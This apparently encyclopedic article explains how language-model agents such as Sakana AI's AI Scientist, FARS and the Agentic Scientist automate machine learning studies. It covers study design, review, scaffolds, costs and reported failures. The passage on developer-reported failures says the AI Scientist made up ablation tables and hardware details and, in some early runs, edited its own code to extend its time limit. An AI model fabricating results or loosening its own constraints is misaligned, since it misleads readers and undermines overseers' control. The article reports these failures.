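# End-to-End Automated Machine Learning Research by Language-Model Agents

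## Machine learning research as a task for software

End-to-end automated machine learning research is the use of software to carry out a whole machine learning study, from choosing a question to writing the paper. In machine learning, programs get better at a task by adjusting themselves to examples. The software that now attempts such studies runs on language models, which are machine learning programs that produce text and code. Several groups have built such systems since 2024. The best known is the AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and academic partners. One of the papers it wrote passed peer review at a 2025 workshop. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), published in *Nature*, describes the system.

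### A small study from start to finish

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a label such as "dog" or "lorry". Classifiers that do well on clean photographs often do much worse on grainy or blurred ones. A researcher might suspect that a new penalty during training would make a classifier more robust, meaning its accuracy would fall less when picture quality drops.

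Training adjusts the numbers inside the classifier, its parameters θ, so as to make a quantity known as the loss as small as possible. Ordinarily the loss is large when the labels are wrong. The researcher's version uses each training image twice, once clean ($x_i$) and once with random noise on top ($\tilde{x}_i$), and adds a charge when the two predictions disagree:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\, d\big(f_\theta(x_i),f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i)\big)\Big]$$

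Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier, $y_i$ is the correct label, $\ell$ measures the error of one prediction, $d$ measures the disagreement between two predictions, and λ sets how heavily disagreement is penalized, with no penalty at λ = 0.

Before writing any code, the researcher searches the literature. The search would soon turn up similar penalties, so the researcher has to find a question that earlier work has not answered. One such question might be whether a classifier trained on noisy images also performs better on blurred images, which were not in its training data. A careless search may lead to a paper that presents an old method under a new name.

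The researcher then writes the code and splits the labelled images into three sets. The researcher fits the parameters on the training set and uses the validation set for choices that training does not make, such as the value of λ. The test set is used only at the end, to measure the accuracy reported in the paper. Choosing λ by test accuracy would inflate that result. On a test set of 10,000 images, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. If the researcher tried twenty equally good values of λ and reported the best test score, that score would be about 0.7 points too high on average by chance, assuming independent errors.

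The researcher uses a benchmark, a public dataset with a fixed scoring method, so that other people can compare their results with the researcher's. For this question, the benchmark would probably be a collection of test photographs with noise, blur and fog at set strengths.

Training is partly random. The parameters start at random values and the images arrive in random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different accuracies. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.6 points and the penalty seems to add 0.5, one run of each version gives a difference with a standard error of about 0.85 points, so the apparent gain could easily be chance. It takes about twelve runs of each version before the gain is twice its standard error. An experiment with too few runs, datasets or models to support its conclusion is called underpowered.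 It is tempting to do too few runs because each one takes computer time.

Researchers also have to measure a gain against a baseline, an existing method that they compare with the new one. The baselines here are the same classifier with ordinary training, and one or two published robustness methods that get as much tuning as the new penalty did. A badly tuned baseline is probably the easiest way to make a new idea look good, and it can happen by accident. An ablation removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. The most important ablation in this study keeps the noisy copies of the images and sets λ to zero. If the classifier is just as robust as before, the gain came from the noisy images rather than the penalty, and an honest paper has to report that instead of the result the researcher set out to show.

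The write-up relates the question to earlier work, describes the method, reports the results in tables and draws a conclusion no stronger than those results support. The supporting artifacts are the code, logs, data and result files needed to check any number in the paper.

### How conferences review papers

In computer science, the most prestigious venue for such a paper is usually a conference, not a journal. The leading machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Review at NeurIPS is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. Reviewers do much the same work at every conference. At ICML, they bid for papers in their own area, assess the correctness and merits of the papers they receive, and then have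 a short written exchange with the authors. ICML does not require them to rerun experiments, so they mostly judge the text. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and decides whether to accept each paper. Reviewers of the same paper often disagree, so any single acceptance depends partly on luck.

NeurIPS has reviewers judge quality, clarity, significance and originality. Running only one seed per method would count against the penalty study's quality, because its claims would lack support. The study would not be original if it had overlooked an earlier paper with the same penalty. If the gain were real but tiny, reviewers might question its significance because they doubt anyone would use the method.

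ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each. It accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27.4% of all submissions but 39% of the 13,763 that reached a decision. Of the other submissions, authors withdrew about 5,000 and the organisers removed 779 for breaking rules. Some of the removed papers cited publications that do not exist. Software flagged suspicious references, and at least three people then looked at each flagged paper.

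A workshop is a smaller meeting alongside a conference, with its own theme, organisers and reviewers, and a lower bar for acceptance. NeurIPS requires strong support for the claims in a main-conference paper, but says that workshop submissions may present ideas that are only partly supported or still in progress. Lu and colleagues give acceptance rates of 70% for the ICLR 2025 workshop I Can't Believe It's Not Better, which seeks interesting negative results in deep learning, and 32% for that year's main conference. At the main NeurIPS conference, a negative result must contradict what people in the field believe, and it needs deeper analysis than the observation that an experiment failed. If the penalty turned out to be useless, the study might suit a workshop on failed ideas but would have little chance of acceptance at the main conference.

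### Earlier machines for discovery

Attempts to automate discovery are much older than language models, and most were outside machine learning. In 1965 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the biologist Joshua Lederberg started DENDRAL, a program for working out a molecule's structure from the fragments it leaves in a mass spectrometer. The program listed every arrangement of a given set of atoms that the rules of chemical bonding permit, and used rules of thumb from expert chemists to shorten the list. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, credit the project's success to detailed chemical knowledge and a narrow problem with a clear measure of success. Douglas Lenat's AM, the Automated Mathematician, had no such measure. Lenat (1976), in *AM*, gave the program 115 elementary concepts about sets and 250 heuristics, rules of thumb for proposing new concepts and rating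 how interesting they were. One heuristic picks out the inputs for which a function gives extreme outputs. Applied to the function that lists a number's divisors, it picks out numbers with very few divisors, such as the primes. AM arrived at the primes and conjectured that every number factors into primes in only one way. It could not prove anything, however, and by Lenat's own account it found no mathematics by itself that was new to the world. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, later attributed its limits to its inability to find new heuristics for the fields it opened up.

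The Robot Scientist Adam, which a group at Aberystwyth University put into service at the end of 2005, added physical experiments. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, report that Adam's software generated 20 hypotheses about which yeast genes encode 13 enzymes whose genes nobody had identified. Robotic equipment grew yeast strains that lacked a candidate gene, with and without particular nutrients, and the software compared their growth with that of normal yeast. The experiments confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. People then verified three of these by hand and found support in the literature for six more. One conclusion about the original 20 hypotheses was wrong. Growth data had seemed to confirm that one gene encodes the enzyme glutaminase, but the gene also helps regulate metabolism in a way that could explain the same data,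 and Adam's model of yeast could not represent that kind of regulation. King (2026), who helped build Adam, calls it the first machine to make novel discoveries through cycles of hypothesis and physical experiment in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*.

### Why machine learning came first

Adam needed a freezer, incubators, liquid handlers and three robot arms, and a typical experiment ran for four days, whereas the penalty study needs only a computer. Lu and colleagues say they concentrated on machine learning because its experiments typically take place entirely on a computer. Each stage of the penalty study reads and produces files, such as papers, code, logs or tables, and language models already work in text and code. A small training run can crash, print an error message and start again without anyone present.

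The older programs also needed people to encode a whole domain in a form that software could search. DENDRAL's builders represented molecules as graphs, Lenat represented concepts as data structures with about 25 slots, and Adam's builders wrote out yeast metabolism in logic. A language model learns from text instead, which makes it far more flexible but also harder to trust. DENDRAL's generator could not propose a molecule that broke the bonding rules, whereas a language model can easily propose a penalty that someone published years ago or an experiment that doesn't test its intended hypothesis.

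*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), focuses on computer-only research because outsiders can inspect the code, experiments and write-ups. But developers often release only part of this material. Of the 24 systems the survey counted, including five from neighbouring fields such as chemistry, 83% had public code but only 38% had the seeds or execution records that another person would need to reproduce a run.

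### Agents, scaffolds and complete studies

A language model alone cannot run the penalty study, because it takes in text, returns text and stops, with no memory from one call to the next. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop where it can call tools, execute code and act on the results. In one turn of the loop, the software around the model might send it the task, a list of available tools and a record of the work so far. The model returns a request, in a fixed format, to run the training script with λ = 0.1. The software runs the script, adds the resulting accuracy or error message to the record, and calls the model again.

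A scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, prompts and order of work. Usage of the term has not settled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" only for the model's instructions, tool descriptions and memory, and "harness" for the code that runs the loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. The broad sense, which covers both, is enough for research systems.

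Anthropic points out that any test of an agent tests the model and the scaffold together. Results also vary from one run to the next. A poor paper may come from an old model or a badly designed scaffold, and readers can't tell which from the paper alone. Longer studies are harder to get right because an early mistake affects every later step. If each of ten steps were correct 95% of the time and no errors were caught later, only about 60% of studies would be free of errors.

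AI "doing research" can refer to activities with very different demands. Much of it is help with one stage of a study. A person runs the study and uses a language model to find related papers, debug the training script or tidy the prose, but still decides what to test and whether the evidence is good enough. Ding and colleagues count a system as an autonomous research agent even if it makes its own decisions only within a single stage, such as proposing ideas, so the label can hide how limited a system's role is.

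Optimising a fixed score is different from doing research. A person chooses the question in advance and writes a program to grade the answers, and the software searches for the answer with the highest grade. Automated machine learning (AutoML) systems did this long before language models were used for it. Auto-WEKA, for example, searched over learning algorithms and their settings together. In the more recent AlphaEvolve, a language model writes candidate programs, which the system ranks using tests specific to the task. If the score were accuracy on blurred photographs, such a system might try thousands of penalties and return a very good one. It would not have to establish why the penalty works or whether anyone had already published it.

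A complete study requires judgments that a predefined score does not settle. The researcher, whether a person or software, has to pick a worthwhile question, choose fair baselines, notice that the λ = 0 ablation has undermined the original idea, and write a conclusion that reflects this. An end-to-end system covers every stage, from choosing an idea to finishing the paper, without a person doing any of them. King sets a stricter test for an AI scientist, which includes revising hypotheses based on results, and he warns that a language model that writes a research paper does not necessarily qualify.

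Even in an end-to-end run, people may choose the broad topic beforehand and select which of the finished papers to make public. Showing only the best of twenty papers makes the system look better than it is, just as reporting only the best result from twenty values of λ makes a method look better than it is.

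## How the AI Scientist turns a topic into a paper

The AI Scientist is a scaffold around language models that other companies trained. Sakana AI and its partners have released two versions. Version 1, from August 2024, edits working code that people wrote for it. Version 2, from April 2025, writes its own code and tries many variants of each experiment. Both generate ideas, run experiments, draft a manuscript and pass it to the Automated Reviewer, a separate program that scores papers.

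### Version 1: editing a template

Version 1 needs a template for each topic, as Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *The AI Scientist*. A template is working starter code with a script that trains a small model and records the results, a script that plots them, and a blank paper in LaTeX, the typesetting language that most machine learning researchers use. The team tested three templates. The first trains diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into samples that resemble their training data, on two-dimensional shapes such as a circle and a dinosaur. The second trains a small language model on the characters of Shakespeare's works and two other collections of text. The third is for studying grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts to answer new ones correctly only much later.

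The system first builds an archive of ideas. People start it with one or two simple examples, such as changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The system then gives a language model the template's code and every idea so far, and prompts it for a different one. The model returns a title, an outline of the code changes and experiments, and its own scores from 1 to 10 for how interesting, novel and feasible the idea is. It has three rounds to revise the idea before the system adds it to the archive.

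The archive can also hold review scores from finished papers, so that later ideas can build on earlier results. In the reported runs, however, the team generated all the ideas before any reviews came back, which let them run the experiments in parallel. They saw no drop in average review scores, but these runs did not test whether the system can learn from its own papers.

Next, the same model that proposed the ideas checks whether each one is new. It has up to ten rounds to search Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. In each round it writes a query and receives only the abstracts of the ten best matches. If it finds a paper that overlaps significantly with the idea, the software discards the idea.

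An open-source coding assistant called Aider, which also runs on a language model, carries out the experiments. Aider plans up to five experiments based on the idea and the template's baseline results. For each experiment, it edits the training script and the software runs it. Aider then takes notes on the results and revises its plan for the next experiment. If a script crashes or runs for more than two hours, the software returns the error to Aider, which has up to four attempts to repair the code. After the last experiment, Aider edits the plotting script and adds a description of each figure to the notes. Version 1 cannot process images, so Aider writes these descriptions without seeing the figures.

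Aider then uses the notes and figures to fill in the blank paper one section at a time, from the introduction to the conclusion, revising each section once. The prompts instruct it to use only real results. Aider writes the related-work section last, after up to 20 rounds of searching for papers to cite. The model writes a short note on where and why to cite each paper it selects, and the software copies in the bibliographic entry so that the model does not have to type it. After another round of editing to remove repetition, the software compiles the paper and returns any LaTeX errors to Aider to correct, for up to five rounds.

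Five experiments with four repairs each, at two hours per attempt, could take 50 hours. Actual runs were far shorter because the templates are small. A batch of about fifty ideas took around 12 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors, roughly two processor-hours per idea.

### A version 1 paper in detail

Lu and colleagues closely examined one diffusion paper, "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", which version 1 produced with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A diffusion model contains a network that removes noise step by step. The idea was to split this network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for local detail, and have it learn how much weight to give each branch at each step. Claude had rated the idea 9 out of 10 for interest and 8 for both novelty and feasibility.

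The paper measures success by KL divergence, which is zero when the generated and real points have the same distribution and grows as the distributions differ more. On the dinosaur shape, KL divergence fell 12.8%, from 0.989 to 0.862. Lu and colleagues confirmed that the numbers in the paper's main results table matched the experiment logs.

The explanation of the gain was less sound. The local branch was supposed to work on an enlarged version of the input. The code turned each point's two coordinates into four numbers but then read only the first two, so the enlargement had no effect. Lu and colleagues suspect the method works instead because two parallel branches can specialise in different parts of the task. The paper also described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 on another shape as a "3.3% improvement", although lower is better. It named the wrong model of processor too, as the system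 had no way of knowing the right one. Lu and colleagues compared the system's performance to that of an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not fully understand why it works.

### Cost and yield of version 1

Lu and colleagues put the cost at around $10–15 per paper, and Sakana AI put it at about $15 in its 2024 announcement. The cost depends heavily on the model and on how many ideas get through each step. The totals below combine Lu and colleagues' results for the three templates.

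| Model | Ideas | Judged new | Experiments completed | Papers completed | Total cost | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 154 | 146 | 83 | 83 | about $750 | about $9 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 136 | 69 | 45 | about $900 | about $20 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 125 | 93 | 90 | about $30 | about $0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 108 | 72 | 72 | about $360 | about $5 |

The last column divides total cost by completed papers, so it includes the money spent on ideas that failed. Claude's ideas failed mostly at the experiment stage, which stopped 63 of the 146 that had passed the novelty check. With GPT-4o, another 24 ideas failed after their experiments had finished, largely because the model had trouble writing LaTeX. The cheap papers from DeepSeek Coder and Llama often lacked whole sections or results, and the team judged Claude's papers the best. Each model assessed the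 novelty of its own ideas, so the "judged new" column doesn't show which model was most original.

### Version 2: four stages without a template

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) built version 2 to fix two weaknesses in version 1. People had to write a new template for every topic, and the system ran its experiments in a single sequence, each building on the one before, which often made the research short-sighted.

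Version 2 starts from a written description of a topic, such as the theme of a workshop. At each step of idea generation, the model can either search Semantic Scholar or finalise its idea. The result resembles a short grant proposal, with a hypothesis, related work, an abstract, planned experiments and likely risks. An example command in hoangyell's guide, *AI Scientist-v2*, generates up to 20 ideas with five rounds of reflection. The prompt includes an instruction to search at least once before finalising an idea. The lines of published code quoted in codepointer's blog post, *Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, contain only this instruction, which a model could ignore, although the post describes it as a forced search.

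The experiments then go through four stages.

| Stage | Work | End of stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary investigation | Write a minimal version of the experiment | A prototype runs successfully |
| 2. Hyperparameter tuning | Adjust settings such as the learning rate to get a solid baseline | Training has stabilised and the code has run on at least two datasets |
| 3. Research agenda | Run the main experiments | The computing budget for the stage runs out |
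| 4. Ablation studies | Remove or vary parts of the method | The computing budget for the stage runs out |

In a supplement to the preprint edition of the *Nature* paper, Lu and colleagues give a different rule for leaving stage 2. The code must outperform a baseline on measures that a language model chose right after the idea stage. A method that runs smoothly but doesn't improve on the baseline would meet the rule in the table but fail this one. In the published code, according to codepointer, a language model decides whether a stage is complete and lists any criteria not yet met.

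### How the search chooses its next experiment

Each stage has its own tree search, which explores many versions of an experiment as branches, extends the promising ones and drops the rest. Each version is a node in the tree. A node stores the plan in words, the experiment script, any error message, the running time, the results, a language model's critique, the plotting script, the location of the figures and comments on them. It also has a status, either "buggy" or "non-buggy". The system creates a node and sets its status in four steps:

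1. A language model writes a plan and a Python script to carry it out.
2. The software runs the script for up to an hour. If the script fails, the software records the error message, marks the node as buggy and goes no further.
3. If the script succeeds, the system reads the results that it saved to files and plots them.
4. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, examines the figures. If it finds a problem such as a missing legend, unclear labels or a misleading plot, the node becomes buggy and keeps the comments for later repair. Otherwise the node is non-buggy.

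A non-buggy node can still be wrong, because its script may run without errors and produce clean figures while testing something other than the intended idea.

The system then selects several nodes to extend in parallel, up to four by default in the published code. With a preset probability it takes a buggy node, and a language model tries to repair the code using the stored error or comments. Otherwise it takes the non-buggy node that a language model rates most promising, based on its results, training progress and figure quality, and tries to improve it. Each new version becomes a child of the node it came from.

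The idea of combining tree search with code-writing models came partly from AIDE, an earlier system that gives every node a single score, such as validation accuracy. Scores are harder to compare in an open-ended study because two nodes may use different loss functions or training details. codepointer found that the prompt for choosing the best node includes a warning about this and an instruction not to rely too heavily on validation loss. The search can therefore handle questions that have no single score, but its direction depends on a language model's judgment, which is harder to check than a score.

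When a stage ends, a language model compares the nodes at the tips of the branches and picks one as the starting point for the next stage. The system also reruns the chosen experiment with new random seeds, three by default in the published code, and computes the mean and standard deviation. These reruns help expose a result that depended on a lucky seed. But three runs are few, given that the penalty study needed about twelve of each version to establish a small gain. New seeds also do not help if the search used test data to choose its best node, because the reruns use the same data.

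Yamada and colleagues' published settings limit the searches to 21, 12, 12 and 12 nodes. If four nodes ran at a time and each took the full hour, the 57 nodes would take a little over 14 hours, close to the team's 15-hour limit for a whole paper. Many papers took only several hours.

### A run on shortcut features

In *Nature*, Lu and colleagues show the tree from a real run on how to stop a neural network from relying on shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has little to do with what the label means. For example, if most of the threes in a set of handwritten digits are red and most of the sevens are blue, a network can learn the colours much faster than the shapes, and it may then classify a blue three as a seven. The system proposed suppressing features that the network learns quickly, so that the network would depend on them less.

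The root node built a colour-biased version of MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, and tested whether slowing down learning in specific weights made the network more robust to the colour shortcut. Another node improved the figures and tuned how much to slow learning, using early stopping, which ends training before the network fits its training data too closely.

One node then fixed a crash during training, made the shortcut signal sharper and went beyond digits by adding CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs labelled for features such as hair colour. Adding a second dataset also helps to meet the usual condition for leaving stage 2.

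Another node corrected how the experiment split its data. Some combinations of colour and digit could be missing from the training or test set, so the node balanced the combinations across both. With ten digits and ten colours there would be 100 combinations, and a strongly biased dataset might contain no blue threes. The test set needs such images to show whether a network has learned shape or colour.

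The system later added Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land, so a model can use the background as a shortcut. In a subsequent node, the system replaced uneven data splits with stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of the groups similar in each split, and switched to a ResNet, an image network, that had been pretrained on other pictures. Another fix kept image data out of tables that could not hold it. The stage 4 ablations varied, among other things, the length of the warm-up period, the strength of the penalty and how the penalty adapted during training.

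Version 1's fixed sequence could not have produced this run, because the system moved from a toy problem to two more realistic datasets and redesigned parts of the experiment along the way. Much of the work in the tree was routine repair of code and data, as in human research. The notes on the tree describe what the nodes changed but do not include accuracies, so they do not establish whether the suppression worked.

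People may have prepared some of the datasets. Version 2 can download datasets from the Hugging Face Hub, a public repository, and its prompt lists ten examples. If a dataset is not on the Hub, a person can download it and add instructions to the prompt. Lu and colleagues list CelebA and Waterbirds separately from the datasets the system got through the Hub, which suggests that someone prepared those two in advance.

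The order of the stages is also a limitation. The system runs ablations last, just before it writes the manuscript. An ablation might show that the gain came from something other than the new idea, as setting λ to zero might in the penalty study. The system can report this in the paper, but it cannot go back and redesign the main experiments.

### Writing, models and cost in version 2

Version 2 no longer uses Aider. A language model writes a script that combines the plots from different stages into the final figures. According to codepointer, this model receives the locations of the result files but not the numbers inside them, so its script has to load the saved data. This makes it harder for the model to invent data points. A reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, then writes the whole paper in one pass and revises it over several rounds.

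The software then uses the vision-language model again, giving it an image of each figure in the paper along with the caption and the passages that refer to the figure. The model checks whether the figure, caption and passages are consistent, whether the figure is readable and whether it appears twice. Version 1 had no such check, and some of its plots were unreadable.

The underlying models changed between the 2025 preprint and the *Nature* paper. In the preprint, Yamada and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for code and GPT-4o for feedback on results and figures. In *Nature*, Lu and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 4 for code and OpenAI's o3 for ideas and code critique, with GPT-4o still examining the figures. If the later set-up produces a better paper, the improvement may come more from the models than from the scaffold.

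SourcePulse's *AI-Scientist-v2 by SakanaAI*, a summary of the published code, puts the cost of the experiments alone at around $15–20 per run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is more than a whole paper cost with version 1. The cost rises if people run an idea several times and keep only the best result.

### What people still supply

In version 1, people supply a template that fixes much of the work in advance, including the datasets, the baseline and the main measures of success. In version 2, people still describe the topic, set limits on nodes and running time, and choose a model for each job. The team chose the models through small pilot runs. They also wrote separate prompts for writing papers in particular formats, including one for a workshop on negative results.

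People also select among the outputs. For their workshop submission, Yamada and colleagues had the system generate about twenty ideas, changed the prompt to favour real-world applications, and generated about twenty more. They picked three of the roughly forty ideas, ran each several times with different seeds, and chose the best manuscript for each. Nobody edited the code, results or text of the chosen papers.

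Lu and colleagues argue that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. That supports calling the papers the system's own work, but it does not show how good a typical run is. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed review, not how often it would. The selection was also partly quality control, because one criterion was whether the code correctly implemented the idea, which the system's own checks do not guarantee. The workshop abstract *The AI Scientist-v2* acknowledges that verifying the outputs is time-intensive, and the price of a run does not include this human labour.

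### Failures the developers report

Lu and colleagues found that version 1 often produced very similar ideas across different runs and even different models. It failed to implement many ideas and implemented others incorrectly, in ways that were hard to notice. In the language-modelling template, for example, a few ideas accidentally let the model see characters it was supposed to predict, which improved the scores only because it made the test easier.

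With at most five experiments per idea, the system also struggled to make fair comparisons. A new method might beat its baseline only because it had more parameters or more computing time. Sometimes the system changed the loss function and then compared the new loss with the old one as if they measured the same thing. It even made mistakes in judging which of two numbers was larger.

The AI Scientist fabricated some results. An early prompt required it always to include confidence intervals and ablation studies, and when it had not run any ablations, it sometimes made up an entire table of them. The team fixed this by instructing it to include only results it had directly observed, though it continued to invent details such as the hardware it had used. In some early runs, the system also changed its own code to extend the time limit on its experiments. Lu and colleagues advised readers not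 to take version 1's scientific claims at face value and to treat the papers as hints for further work.

Version 2 addresses some of these problems with the ability to inspect its figures, many more experiments, and a separate stage for ablations. But in *Nature*, Lu and colleagues list its common failures as underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations, experimental errors, a lack of methodological rigour, inaccurate citations, and figures duplicated in the main text and appendix. Sakana AI also wrote in its 2026 announcement that the system can struggle with complex code. More experiments don't necessarily help when the code tests the wrong thing, since every later node may inherit the mistake.

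## Later systems built on coding agents

Much of the AI Scientist's scaffold uses templates and repeated repairs to get working code from a language model. General coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have since taken over most of that work. They can read a whole project, edit many files, run the code and fix what breaks. Developers of research systems could then use their scaffolds for other purposes, such as dividing a long study into steps and checking whether the results support the paper's claims.

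### Agent Laboratory and AI-Researcher

Two systems from 2025 came before most of this change. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) carries out a person's idea instead of finding its own. It gives the same language model different roles, such as PhD student, postdoc and engineer. The "PhD student" searches for papers, reads some in full and builds a collection. It then agrees on a plan with the "postdoc", and the "engineer" prepares the data.

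A module called mle-solver runs the experiments. It keeps a pool of its best programs, picks one, and edits some lines or rewrites the whole file. If the new program crashes, the module tries up to three times to repair it. If the program runs, a language model scores it from 0 to 1 on how closely the code and output follow the plan. Another module, paper-solver, improves the report in a similar way, using scores from an adapted version of the AI Scientist's automated reviewer.

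In co-pilot mode, a person checks the work after each step and can send it back with notes. Outside researchers gave co-pilot papers an average of 4.38 out of 10, compared with 3.8 for autonomous papers. The average accepted paper at NeurIPS 2024 scored 5.85. Human guidance improved the scores for quality and soundness but hardly changed the score for contribution. The samples were small, with 15 autonomous papers, and the co-pilot papers were partly on different topics.

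Producing a paper cost $2.33 in model fees with GPT-4o and $13.10 with o1-preview, an early reasoning model. With GPT-4o, the experiments took about seven minutes, and writing the report accounted for about three quarters of the cost. The system could not manage a code repository on its own, so the scaffold had to supply the right files at each step. Sometimes every method in an experiment scored 0%, and the system never corrected the fault.

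AI-Researcher (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a system from the University of Hong Kong, starts with 10 to 15 papers that the user chooses. The user can also supply the research idea, or the system can propose five directions and develop the most promising one. The system finds at least five related code repositories. To keep the mathematics and the code consistent, it breaks the idea into small concepts and looks up, for each one, the formula in a paper and the code that implements it.

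A code agent first tries the method on a small amount of data. An advisor agent compares the code with the list of concepts and requests changes. The full experiments begin only after this trial succeeds. The advisor's check addresses a weakness of version 2 of the AI Scientist, whose scripts could run without errors while testing the wrong thing. But the advisor is also a language model and can make mistakes.

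### FARS

With its Fully Automated Research System (FARS), the company Analemma tried to run such a system continuously. The run started on 12 February 2026, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), a study of tools for overseeing the system's output. After 228 hours it had produced 100 papers at a reported cost of $104,000, according to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The run continued to 417 hours and 166 papers. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the final cost at about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper, including graphics processor rental.

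Analemma gave the system nine starting topics, such as continual learning and memory in AI agents, and let it explore beyond them. More than half of the papers, 94 of 166, were on other topics. Each study went through four stages:

1. **Ideation.** One agent searches the literature and writes proposals, another summarises papers, a third criticises weak directions and a fourth accepts, rejects or returns each proposal. After repeated failures the system takes the best draft available, so a proposal can go forward without meeting the usual standard.
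2. **Planning.** An agent turns the proposal into a structured list of tasks, starting with the software set-up and the baselines and ending with further analysis.
3. **Experiment.** The scaffold hands over one task at a time. A review agent checks the approach against the proposal before the work starts, and ordinary software checks that the output is complete.
4. **Writing.** An analysis agent links each central claim to the experiments that support it. A separate agent then writes the paper from this outline.

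FARS includes a planning stage because language models in long projects try to do everything in one pass and often declare a task complete after a shallow attempt. After the main experiments, FARS also checks whether the evidence supports the hypothesis. If not, it skips further analysis and can write the study up as a negative result.

Analemma recruited volunteers to review the papers and gave them access to the code and logs. Fifty-five volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers, with an average rating of about 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 was the threshold for acceptance. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. About 93% of the reviews criticised the experiments, most often for using too few datasets or settings, even though reviewers were told not to penalise short papers. The detailed planning kept the studies in order but did not ensure that they had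 enough evidence.

### One agent with short instructions

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach. Its scaffold, ResearchArena, gives an ordinary coding agent a field of computer science and a short guideline for each stage that specifies what the agent must deliver but not how to do the research. The same agent finds an idea, runs the experiments, writes the paper and revises its work.

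Zhang and colleagues tested three agents, each running a model from its own developer: Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 in Codex, and K2.5 in Kimi Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 fields, producing 117 papers for about $1,000, or $9 per paper. The team compared this with FARS's first bill of $104,000 and concluded that their papers were roughly 100 times cheaper. The price gap is weak evidence of relative efficiency, because FARS had a cluster of 160 graphics processors and each ResearchArena study used at most one.

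The team judged that none of the 117 low-cost papers would meet the standard of a leading conference, but the papers show that an elaborate scaffold is no longer needed to produce a complete paper. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch is even simpler, but it only edits a training program to improve a fixed score.

### Sakana AI's Agentic Scientist

In October 2026, Sakana AI released a successor to the AI Scientist that uses coding agents throughout. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can assist a researcher or run a study by itself. A controller program manages several agents in parallel and checks their work against rubrics, which are written lists of conditions the work must meet. In the penalty study, for example, a rubric might require the baselines to get as much tuning as the new method.

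The first stage sets up the task. People can write the task themselves or give a short research brief to an agent that drafts it. Every task needs a starting program and an evaluation program that scores each new version. It can also have a second evaluation program that is used only after the search. When an agent drafts the task, another agent checks that the two evaluations use separate data, like validation and test sets.

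In the second stage, the investigation, each worker runs a series of cycles, and each cycle uses two agents. An ideation agent reads the earlier results and writes a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan and a rubric. It cannot run experiments or change code. An execution agent then writes and tests new versions of the program within a fixed budget. At the end of each cycle, the worker shares its conclusions with the other workers.

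An idea counts as complete when one attempt satisfies every item in its rubric. Separately, a program becomes the worker's new best version when the evaluation program accepts it as correct and gives it a higher score, even if it doesn't pass the whole rubric.

In the third stage, agents compare the winning program with the starting program and design ablations that each remove one of the changes. They can repeat these runs with several seeds. In the fourth stage, a writing agent drafts the paper and maps each claim to its source in the results. An audit agent checks for numbers that do not match the data and conclusions that overstate the results, and reports any problems to the writing agent.

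Unlike both versions of the AI Scientist, the system does not require a literature search when it forms ideas. The agents often search the web anyway, but the formal search for related papers happens during writing, too late to choose a different question.

### What the Agentic Scientist found

The only paper sent to outside reviewers was produced with human guidance. It concerned Error Diffusion, a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each part of a network contributed to an error. Researchers at Sakana AI chose the topic, the benchmarks and the first rubrics. A development version of the system extended the method from classifying two categories to classifying many, and reached 96.7% accuracy on handwritten digits. The researchers then moved the work to simulated control tasks.

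They also checked the code, results and references before submission. Among other corrections, they replaced a claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one with one that the two perform about equally. ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted the paper as a talk after one strong accept, one weak accept and one weak reject. This is evidence that the system can help researchers produce a publishable paper, but not that it can do so alone.

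The team also describes three case studies in which the system worked autonomously on tasks they had set up. The first started from the paper and code for Doc-to-LoRA, a method that two team members had helped develop. In this method, one network reads a document and produces a small change to a language model's weights, so that the model can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. Long documents produce several such changes, and merging them can mix up facts.

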